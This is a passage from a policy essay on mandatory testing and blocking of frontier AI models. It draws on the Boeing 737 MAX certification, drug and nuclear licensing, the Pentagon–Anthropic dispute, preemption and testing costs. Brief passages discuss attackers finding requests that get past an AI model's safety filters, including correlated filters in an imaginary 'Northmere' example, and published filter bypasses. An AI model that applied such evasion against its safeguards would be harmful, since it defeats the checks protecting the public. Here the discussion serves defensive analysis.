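Oversight continues after an aircraft enters service. A manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that certain dangerous failures have occurred, and pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system. The FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of a type.

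A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It cannot make rules, but it can criticize the FAA, which makes them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives an example from 2013, when a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston. The FAA grounded the U.S. 787 fleet nine days later. After investigating, the NTSB blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the flaw during certification.

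### How much safer has flying become?

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. That record ended in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

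Certification explains only part of the improvement in aviation safety. Jet engines were more reliable than piston engines, and pilots began to practice emergencies in simulators. Since the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA have studied safety data together and voluntarily agreed on many improvements. Often private invention and regulation both mattered. For example, engineers at a private company developed an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and the FAA made it compulsory after a 1974 crash in Virginia killed 92 people.

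Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, because no country has run a large modern airline industry without safety regulation. The record shows that an industry can grow very large under strict approval rules, but not how many lives those rules saved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

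The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87 percent. These employees, called authorized representatives, worked for Boeing but were supposed to represent the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that important information did not reach the agency:

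- **November 2012:** A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- **June 2013:** Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed.
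- **March 2016:** Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.
- **June 2016:** An authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight. Colleagues dismissed them, and the FAA did not hear about them.

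Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had told the crew how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but not this step, so the next crew did not know about it.

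In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on March 13. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

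### What the inquiries found and what changed

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But it also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's authorized representatives were not independent enough. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that a panel of aviation authorities from several countries also blamed the FAA's "limited involvement". AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the panel found nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system.

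More testing by the regulator might not have helped. The FAA says its own experts tested MCAS in flight during certification. They had not learned enough from Boeing to recognize how dangerous a false reading could be.

Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing had to fix three faults in its MCAS flight-control software: it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly and had too much control over the aircraft (FAA, 2022). But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails.

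In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. In 2022, the FAA told manufacturers to investigate and report any interference with authorized representatives, who can now speak directly to FAA officials. These reforms focused on design and did not prevent a failure in production. In January 2024, a plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. A month later, an expert panel that Congress had ordered made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA.

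The FAA continues to delegate certification work to Boeing. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it restored the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In October, after years of delays, it certified the MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing designs.

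### Lessons for delegated AI testing

A regulator that lets AI companies run official tests would face the same conflict of interest as the FAA, with less experience and fewer settled rules. Boeing's authorized representatives had the expertise to notice several of the MAX's problems, but 39 percent of those who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey said they felt "undue pressure". Employees who test AI models need a way to report directly to the regulator and protection from retaliation.

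A company should not decide what counts as new. Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system, and an AI developer has a similar reason to present a new model as a minor update. The EU Code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from external evaluation, relying first on the developer's own judgment, which an outsider should confirm.

Developers should also have to hand over every test result that bears on a serious risk, including results they consider irrelevant. Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about the pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond. Testers should examine the whole product, because a model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous when it can run code or use a company's internal systems.

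Fines alone may not change a large company's behavior. In 2015, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases and investigations. It had earned more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the years they covered. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more than the settlement.

### How AI resembles aviation, and how it differs

A few companies build most large airliners, and a few build most frontier models. In both industries the manufacturers have much of the expertise, customers cannot judge the product's safety themselves, and a failure can kill people who never chose to use the product. One design flaw can also affect every copy. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had the same technical cause, and an attack that gets past one copy of a model's safeguards will usually work on the others.

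The most important difference is that engineers can say in some detail how an aircraft might fail. FAA guidance says that a failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and an accident requires two such sensors to fail independently in the same hour:

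(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 in 10 billion

A system that relies on one sensor, as MCAS did, lacks the protection of a second. The calculation also fails if one cause, such as ice, can disable both sensors, so engineers try to rule out shared causes.

AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) describes how aviation standards evolved over 72 years, partly through lessons from accident investigations. AI regulators cannot wait for a series of catastrophes, so they will have to learn more from near misses.

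Models also change much faster than aircraft. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra a month after GPT-6 Astra, while getting even an amended aircraft certificate usually takes at least three years. If certifying a model took that long, the developer would probably have replaced it several times before the process finished.

An applicant tells the FAA what its aircraft is for, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may write software in one office and give medical advice in another. A regulator could certify the model for a particular job, such as reading X-rays, but nobody could test it on every job customers might give it.

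Aircraft designers mostly plan for bad weather, worn parts and human error, whereas AI developers face people who want to misuse a model and look for ways around its safeguards. A filter that passed every test in March may fail in April because someone has published a new way to bypass it.

Withdrawing a model from use can be easier or much harder than grounding an aircraft. The developer can switch a model off within minutes if it runs only on the company's own computers, but no regulator can recall every copy once the weights are public or stolen.

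### Example: two safeguards instead of two sensors

*Northmere, the imaginary developer, protects its model with two filters. Each misses 1 percent of dangerous requests.*

If the filters fail independently, both will miss only 1 request in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But Northmere trained both filters on similar data, so a request that gets past one will often get past the other. In the worst case, they miss the same requests, and the second filter adds nothing. The combined failure rate is then 1 in 100, a hundred times the calculated rate. An attacker will also look for requests that get past both. In its own tests, Northmere could measure how often the filters fail together, but it could not be sure the result would hold for a new method of attack.

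### What drug approval shows

In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring companies to show that new drugs are safe before selling them. In 1962, Congress also required proof that drugs work. It acted after thalidomide, a sedative that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad.

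Proof before sale is practical for drugs because researchers can compare a group that takes the drug with one that doesn't, and measure both harm and benefit. The drug also stays the same after the trial. Companies test drugs on progressively more people, typically starting with dozens of volunteers and expanding to thousands of patients. AI regulators could still copy this approach, with developers releasing a model to a few vetted users first, then to more as evidence accumulates.

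Slow drug approval also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad drug. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the change saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. These figures depend on many assumptions, but they are a reason to give a regulator enough staff to decide quickly.

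Amodei wants aviation-style approval for AI but faster approval for drugs. He argues that AI creates new dangers very quickly, in a field where governments have little experience. He sees the opposite problem in drug regulation, where procedures assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe, and typically take seven or eight years. He expects AI to produce many more drugs, and to make them safer and more predictable, so without reform the system would "simply jam or overload".

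The two positions are consistent if he is right about future drugs. He wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments only once such methods work. But he worries that drug regulators cannot keep up with new drugs. An AI regulator could fall behind new AI systems in the same way, so a drug agency with that problem is a poor model for it.

### What nuclear licensing shows

American power companies need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and operate a reactor. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission tightened its rules while many plants were under construction, which forced expensive redesigns. It did not authorize another new power reactor until 2012.

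Regulation was only one cause. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, high interest rates made long projects expensive, and builders made costly mistakes. The commission authorized four reactors in 2012. Licensing the two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had taken about four years, and they then took more than a decade to enter service. The owners of the other two, in South Carolina, abandoned them during construction.

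The nuclear case still shows how incentives can make a regulator too cautious. The public blames the regulator for an accident but rarely for a plant that is never built, even if a coal plant pollutes the air instead. An AI regulator might likewise hold back a model that could have helped defenders fix dangerous software flaws. Nuclear projects have also suffered from rules that changed partway through. The FAA avoids this problem by normally judging a new airliner against the rules in force on the date of the application, for up to five years. An AI regulator could keep its tests unchanged after a developer applies, though for weeks instead of years.

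### Which parts could AI regulators borrow now?

| Part of the aviation system | Could regulators borrow it now? | What AI still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of failures and near misses | Yes | A legal definition that does not depend on injury |
| A separate accident investigator | Yes | Power to obtain records and publish findings |
| Agreed test plans before testing starts | Yes | Regular updates as tests improve |
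| Direct contact between company testers and officials | Yes | Protection from retaliation |
| Grounding | Partly | A way to deal with public or stolen weights |
| Delegation of routine checks | Not yet | Settled standards for what counts as routine |
| A type certificate | Not yet | An agreed level of safety and tests that predict behavior in use |

A separate investigator would probably bring the quickest benefit. The House committee spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX and received about 600,000 pages of records. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact what they published.

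The FAA meant delegation for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that its own engineers could concentrate on anything new. Delegation may look like the easiest part of the aviation system to copy because AI companies already test their own models, but almost everything about a frontier model is new. Until standards exist, outsiders should run or closely supervise the tests for the most serious risks.

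Officials could still block a model when testers demonstrate a serious danger, because that doesn't require the complete safety standard that a type certificate would. Without such a standard, an official who lets a release go ahead can say only that testers found no unacceptable danger in the time they had.

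## Who should be able to block a model, and what would restrain that power?

An official with the power to block dangerous models can also block a safe one, by mistake or to punish its developer. Legislators can limit that risk by deciding who must prove what, how soon a judge reviews an order, and when the order expires. Those choices also determine what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be, because a test that finds no danger does little to prove that a model is safe.

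### Five ways to stop a model

The party with the burden of proof has to convince whoever decides the case, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

| Method | Who usually has to prove what | If the evidence is unclear | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer, that the model meets the conditions | The model waits | MONITOR Act |
| Agency order after a failed assessment | The agency, on its own record | The agency's view usually prevails | EU AI Act |
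| Court order | The agency, to a judge | The model stays available | Anthropic's draft bill |
| Emergency suspension | The agency, provisionally at first and fully later | The model goes offline briefly, then returns | FRONTIER Act, July version |
| Fines or liability | The government or the injured person, afterwards | The developer decides | SB 53 |

Requiring approval before release gives officials the most power, because they can hold a model back by doing nothing. A legislature could reverse that default by setting a deadline after which a developer may release its model unless the agency has refused it. But an overworked agency might then refuse any model it had not had time to examine.

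When an agency issues an order itself, the developer has to challenge it. American courts usually ask whether the agency's decision was reasonable on the evidence it had, not whether they would have made the same one, so the agency can win a close case. Anthropic's draft bill would remove that advantage, because the judge would not defer to the Commerce Department. Senate negotiators considered giving the government more power than Anthropic's bill would, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under their September plan, the government could block an unsafe model and the company would have to go to court to reverse the decision.

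The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) requires the government to meet a higher burden as a case proceeds. The Secretary of Commerce needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk to issue a provisional order, and can skip advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order.

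Fines and liability leave the decision to the developer, which may hold a model back if it expects to pay for the harm. This works poorly for the largest harms. A company with revenue of $2 billion could not pay for an epidemic that caused $100 billion in damage, so it has little financial reason to worry about most of that damage. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That may persuade more firms to evaluate models, but it removes one reason to do so carefully.

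### Example: two evaluators disagree

*One evaluator puts the chance that a new model from Northmere, the imaginary developer, will cause a catastrophe within a year at 1 in 100. Another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The law treats anything above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable, and officials find the two evaluators equally credible.*

The two reports don't establish whether the risk is above or below the limit, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If Northmere needs approval, it must show that the risk is below the limit, and the model waits because it hasn't. If the agency needs a court order to block the model, Northmere can launch because the agency hasn't shown that the risk is too high.

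An emergency power would let the Secretary suspend the model for 45 days while a third evaluator examined it, but only if the danger was imminent. A model that would help someone build a weapon over the next year might not qualify. If the law relied on fines, Northmere would decide for itself, and it would have an obvious reason to believe the more favorable report.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Giving each evaluator equal weight, the expected loss is:

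(1/100 + 1/10,000) ÷ 2 × $100 billion ≈ $505 million

If a delay would cost $150 million, holding the model back is the better choice on average, but the government would lose in court. A legislature that puts the burden of proof on the government should therefore let it win by showing a substantial chance that the risk exceeds the limit. Requiring proof that a catastrophe is more likely than not would make the power to block a model almost useless.

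### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Opponents of a blocking power fear that officials would use it to favor friendly companies, punish critics, or demand unrelated changes, such as different political answers, in return for approving a model. A dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026 shows that this fear is reasonable.

The Defense Department was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit every lawful use. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

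Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the measures. She called punishing the company for bringing public scrutiny to the government's position "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also reasoned that the department could stop using Claude if it distrusted the model.

The government argued that a supplier should not dictate how the military uses a lawful tool, and that Anthropic might disable or change the model during an operation. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. Both rulings were preliminary.

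In the contract dispute, senior officials used a security power against a company that had publicly disagreed with them. They did so without any AI licensing law, which weakens the argument that refusing to create a blocking power protects companies from political pressure. Because the dispute concerned a contract, it does not show how a safety regulator would treat a failed test. No public evidence proves that the June export restrictions on Anthropic's models were also retaliation, but without a published standard, outsiders could not rule it out.

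### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Anthropic suggests letting an agency block a model only for violations on a closed list, which would prevent it from blocking one over a military contract. But if a lenient evaluator and the company both called a model safe, the government could not act even if its own scientists had found a serious danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues instead that the government must always keep the authority to act when private evaluators fail. A legislature could satisfy both by adding to the list any danger that government testers have demonstrated and a second team has reproduced.

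A closed list in one statute also doesn't limit powers granted by other statutes. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure is exclusive only for imminent catastrophic risk. Hegseth had cited a risk to the military's supply chain, so the act would probably not have stopped him.

Anthropic's framework would also apply the same standards to all models with equivalent capabilities. This is hard to enforce when a larger token budget can change a model's score severalfold. A company that suspects favoritism would need to see how the agency tested its competitors' models, which is impossible if the benchmarks are secret. The agency could at least publish its reasons for every decision, including decisions not to act, and let a judge examine the classified parts.

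Fast judicial review has the best record of these safeguards. Anthropic won its injunction 17 days after it sued. But the appeals court's refusal shows that judges may be reluctant to overrule the government on national security, especially when they cannot assess the technical evidence themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary makes the final determination after the hearing on the Secretary's own order, so a company may not reach an independent judge for weeks. Review is then available only in the federal courts in Washington, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

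The act's expiry rules go beyond the 45- and 90-day limits. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, must lift an order once the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a company's request to lift one. Congress receives a copy of every order. But the Secretary can keep renewing a final order as long as new findings support it.

Even 45 days is a long time when a company may plan to release new models a month apart. An official who wanted to hurt a company could do so with one order, even if it later lapsed. Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so it could delay the company's next product. The Secretary may also restrict access by "particular persons or categories of persons", which would let officials choose a model's customers, as they did in June. They would at least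 have to explain the danger in writing.

An expiry date on provisional orders would protect companies better if a judge had to confirm each order within about two weeks. The government could still act immediately, but it would soon have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration.

### Compelled speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so companies could use it to challenge compulsory risk reports. It also limits the government's power to silence people, which companies could use to challenge a requirement to get approval.

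In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. Test results fit that description fairly well, but an overall judgment of catastrophic risk may not. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a California rule that made online businesses assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the rule was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject and pushed them to censor other people's speech.

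Supporters of risk reports can answer that the California rule was about the effect of words and images on children, while a frontier test checks whether a product helps build a weapon or breaks into a network. Drug companies have to report test results too. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's law on disclosing AI training data while xAI challenged it. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to report methods and results and leaving the overall judgment to an independent evaluator.

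A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens, and courts are especially hostile to it. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. In 1979, a federal judge did stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

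These cases matter only if releasing a model counts as speech, which courts have not settled. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. A rule against models that can carry out cyberattacks resembles the order in *Corley*, while a rule against models that explain dangerous biology is closer to the *Progressive* case. A developer that publishes its weights also has a stronger claim that it is speaking than one that sells access to a service.

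If a court did apply the strictest rules, the blocking method would matter a great deal. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) struck down a film licensing system and set out the requirements for a lawful one: the censor must go to court and prove its case, any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and the ruling must come quickly. Approval before release would be the most vulnerable method, since the developer has to wait and usually has to prove its case. Anthropic's draft bill would be the safest. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government but makes the company start the court case.

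The main reply is *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which held that a permit system that doesn't regulate the content of speech can omit some of these procedures, but must have clear standards and give applicants access to a court. A law that let officials block models only for measured dangers might qualify. Officials who used it to demand different political answers from a model would lose that defense, so the First Amendment also protects companies against one of the abuses they fear most.

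### Washington and the states

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. Companies want this because a model released online reaches every state at once. The Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's blueprint as "reverse federalism," in which Congress would copy the state laws into a federal one and then preempt the states. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

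The patchwork of state laws is a small problem so far. The three laws are very similar, and a company that meets the shortest reporting deadline meets them all. The patchwork would become a serious problem if states adopted different tests and pass marks, or if several states could each block a model.

Safety groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed. They doubt that Congress will keep a law up to date, and the states have acted first. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot repeal them.

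The next attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version, but the draft's text did not distinguish this from preemption.

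The draft was not obviously weaker than the laws it would have replaced. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's duties closely matched theirs, and its penalties reached $1 million a day. Critics worried more about what states could do next. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts.

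The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, narrowed the ban to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the change in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. However, the sponsors' summary no longer gave an expiry date, so the ban could be permanent. The ban also did not clearly cover a state power to shut models down, which California's governor has since proposed.

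The Senate plan discussed in September would still have overridden state laws, a step that ARI and the rest of the coalition opposed in their letter. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Anthropic's position on preemption has been inconsistent. Its June framework says Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime is at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest proposals. Its later draft bill contained weaker measures but would still have preempted state frontier AI laws, though the company has promised to revise that part. According to their sponsors, Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI Act would both let states set their own safeguards.

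Congress could treat testing and blocking differently. It could set minimum testing duties, let states add to them, and require states to accept a federal test report for any risk the report covers, so developers would not have to repeat tests. Emergency orders are better suited to a single national authority, because one state's order could in practice take a model away from the whole country. But a national authority may refuse to act for political reasons. If Congress takes the emergency power away from the states, it should at least let a state attorney general ask a federal court to order a suspension, on the same evidence the Secretary would need.

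## What would mandatory testing cost, and who would gain from it?

Fees for outside testing would be tiny compared with what the largest developers spend on AI, but a small company might struggle to pay them. Users could also lose far more from a long wait for results than the tests would cost. The total cost therefore depends mostly on which companies a law covers and how long it delays a release.

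### What evaluators charge

No law has yet required a frontier developer to buy a full outside audit, so the available figures are estimates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit, in which auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff in several departments, might cost $1 million or more. Continuous access for auditors could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues call these figures loose and very uncertain, and many of them have a professional interest in auditing, which gives them a reason to make it look affordable.

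The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, estimated compliance costs under a demanding draft of the EU AI Act in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). For a model trained with 10^26 operations, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of the roughly €2 billion needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it would cost about €820,000, or 1.34 percent of the investment. The larger model would cost 33 times as much to build but less than twice as much to bring into compliance. The final Act differs from that draft, so the estimates are still useful only for showing that compliance takes a smaller share of the investment for larger models.

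Running an existing public test is cheap. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on reducing the cost of testing AI agents, reports that one pass through a standard set of software tasks costs from several hundred dollars to just over $2,200.

Building a new test can cost much more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At that price, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had tested a model. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but put other people's systems at risk.

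Developers also worry about losing trade secrets. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Jordan Mills, 2026) describes an August pilot in which Google DeepMind and four partners ran tests inside a secure computing environment that hid the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. The pilot used one of Google's smaller models, and the method does not suit an evaluator who needs to examine the weights.

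Taxpayers would bear some of the cost too. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. If six companies also paid $5 million each, the total would be $130 million a year. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Testing would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of one by:

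$130 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.13 percentage points, or about 1 in 770

Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and this calculation leaves out the cost of delay.

### Who can afford $5 million?

Testing costs depend more on the model's dangers than on the developer's income, so they take a larger share of a smaller company's budget. A bill of $5 million a year would take 0.5 percent of a $1 billion research budget and 10 percent of a $50 million one.

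Size thresholds remove most of this problem. The table compares the same $5 million with the least a company could spend on AI and still fall under each rule.

| Rule | Lowest AI spending covered | $5 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan bill | $100 million in a year | 5 percent |
| FRONTIER Act (July), yearly audit | $1 billion over three years | 1.5 percent |
| Anthropic's framework, spending test | $1 billion in a year | 0.5 percent |
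| FRONTIER Act (July), review by an IVO | $10 billion over three years | 0.15 percent |

The company with the $50 million budget falls below every threshold in the table. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's audit duty also applies only to companies with revenue above $50 million, so a company that had raised money but sold little would be exempt. An audit of written procedures should also cost much less than $5 million.

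The EU protects small companies less reliably because its threshold, 10^25 operations, is based on compute alone. In 2023, The Future Society estimated that a model at that threshold required an investment of about €234 million, which few small companies could raise. As compute gets cheaper, more of them will cross the threshold.

Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that "it's hard to imagine a startup meeting" a threshold based on annual revenue. WIRED countered that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so a handful of promising startups might meet it. A startup that can raise billions can also pay for an audit. A slow or unpredictable review is a greater danger to it.

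### Do the leading companies want to shut out rivals?

Critics accuse the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture, shaping regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people were using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". He was responding to Anthropic's report that Chinese hackers had used Claude.

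Anthropic and its allies can reply that their proposals would bind the companies that make them. Anthropic's framework would subject its own models to outside review and could let an agency block its next release, while exempting most startups. This is a good answer to the claim that the rules target small companies, but a company can still profit from a rule that binds it if the rule costs its rivals more. If Anthropic paid $5 million for testing and the same rule kept out a competitor that would have taken $50 million of its profit, Anthropic would be $45 million better off.

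Several kinds of evidence would support the charge:

- The proposal requires what its sponsor already does and its rivals do not.
- It contains requirements that keep competitors out without making models safer.
- The company lobbies privately for something different from what it supports in public.
- Fewer companies enter the market after the rule takes effect than in similar places without it.

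There is some evidence of the first kind. Anthropic's framework, like its 2025 transparency proposal, would require much that the company already does, so it would burden less open rivals more. But a framework proposed by a company that sincerely believed in its own practices would do the same.

Anthropic's private draft bill differed from its public framework mostly by restraining the government. That looks more like an attempt to limit regulators' power over Anthropic than a plan to exclude startups. Opponents of such rules have commercial interests too. Meta, LeCun's employer, had built much of its AI strategy on publishing weights. Legislators would do better to examine how each clause would affect competitors than to guess at anyone's motives.

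### What happened to new companies under other rules?

No country has had mandatory testing of frontier AI long enough to show how it affects competition. The closest evidence comes from privacy law and medical device regulation.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store around the time the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new ones then fell by half. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent after the law took effect. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors, which made the market 17 percent more concentrated.

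These results show that a well-meant rule can help large companies. But the privacy law covered even a single programmer selling an app, while the American AI proposals exempt nearly everyone. The results are therefore better evidence for keeping the proposals' thresholds than for rejecting mandatory testing.

Medical devices are a closer comparison because American regulators review the riskiest ones before sale. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the first competitors to follow it. Small firms were less likely to be first. Reviews became meaningfully faster after the regulator published objective guidelines, while the novelty of the technology made little difference to review times. An AI regulator could therefore help new companies by publishing its requirements early, even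 if it has to keep some test questions secret.

### What does delay cost?

Jordan Mills cites a survey conducted for ACT | The App Association, a trade group, which estimated that European and British technology startups each lose €94,000 to €322,000 a year because rules delay their AI launches. The group lobbies against such rules. The survey also covered startups, not frontier developers, so it is little help in estimating what a month's delay to a frontier model would cost.

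*Northmere, the imaginary developer, has a new model that would save its customers $10 million a day more than the old one. Outside testing takes 20 business days, or 28 calendar days.*

If testing starts only when the model is otherwise ready, customers lose:

28 × $10 million = $280 million

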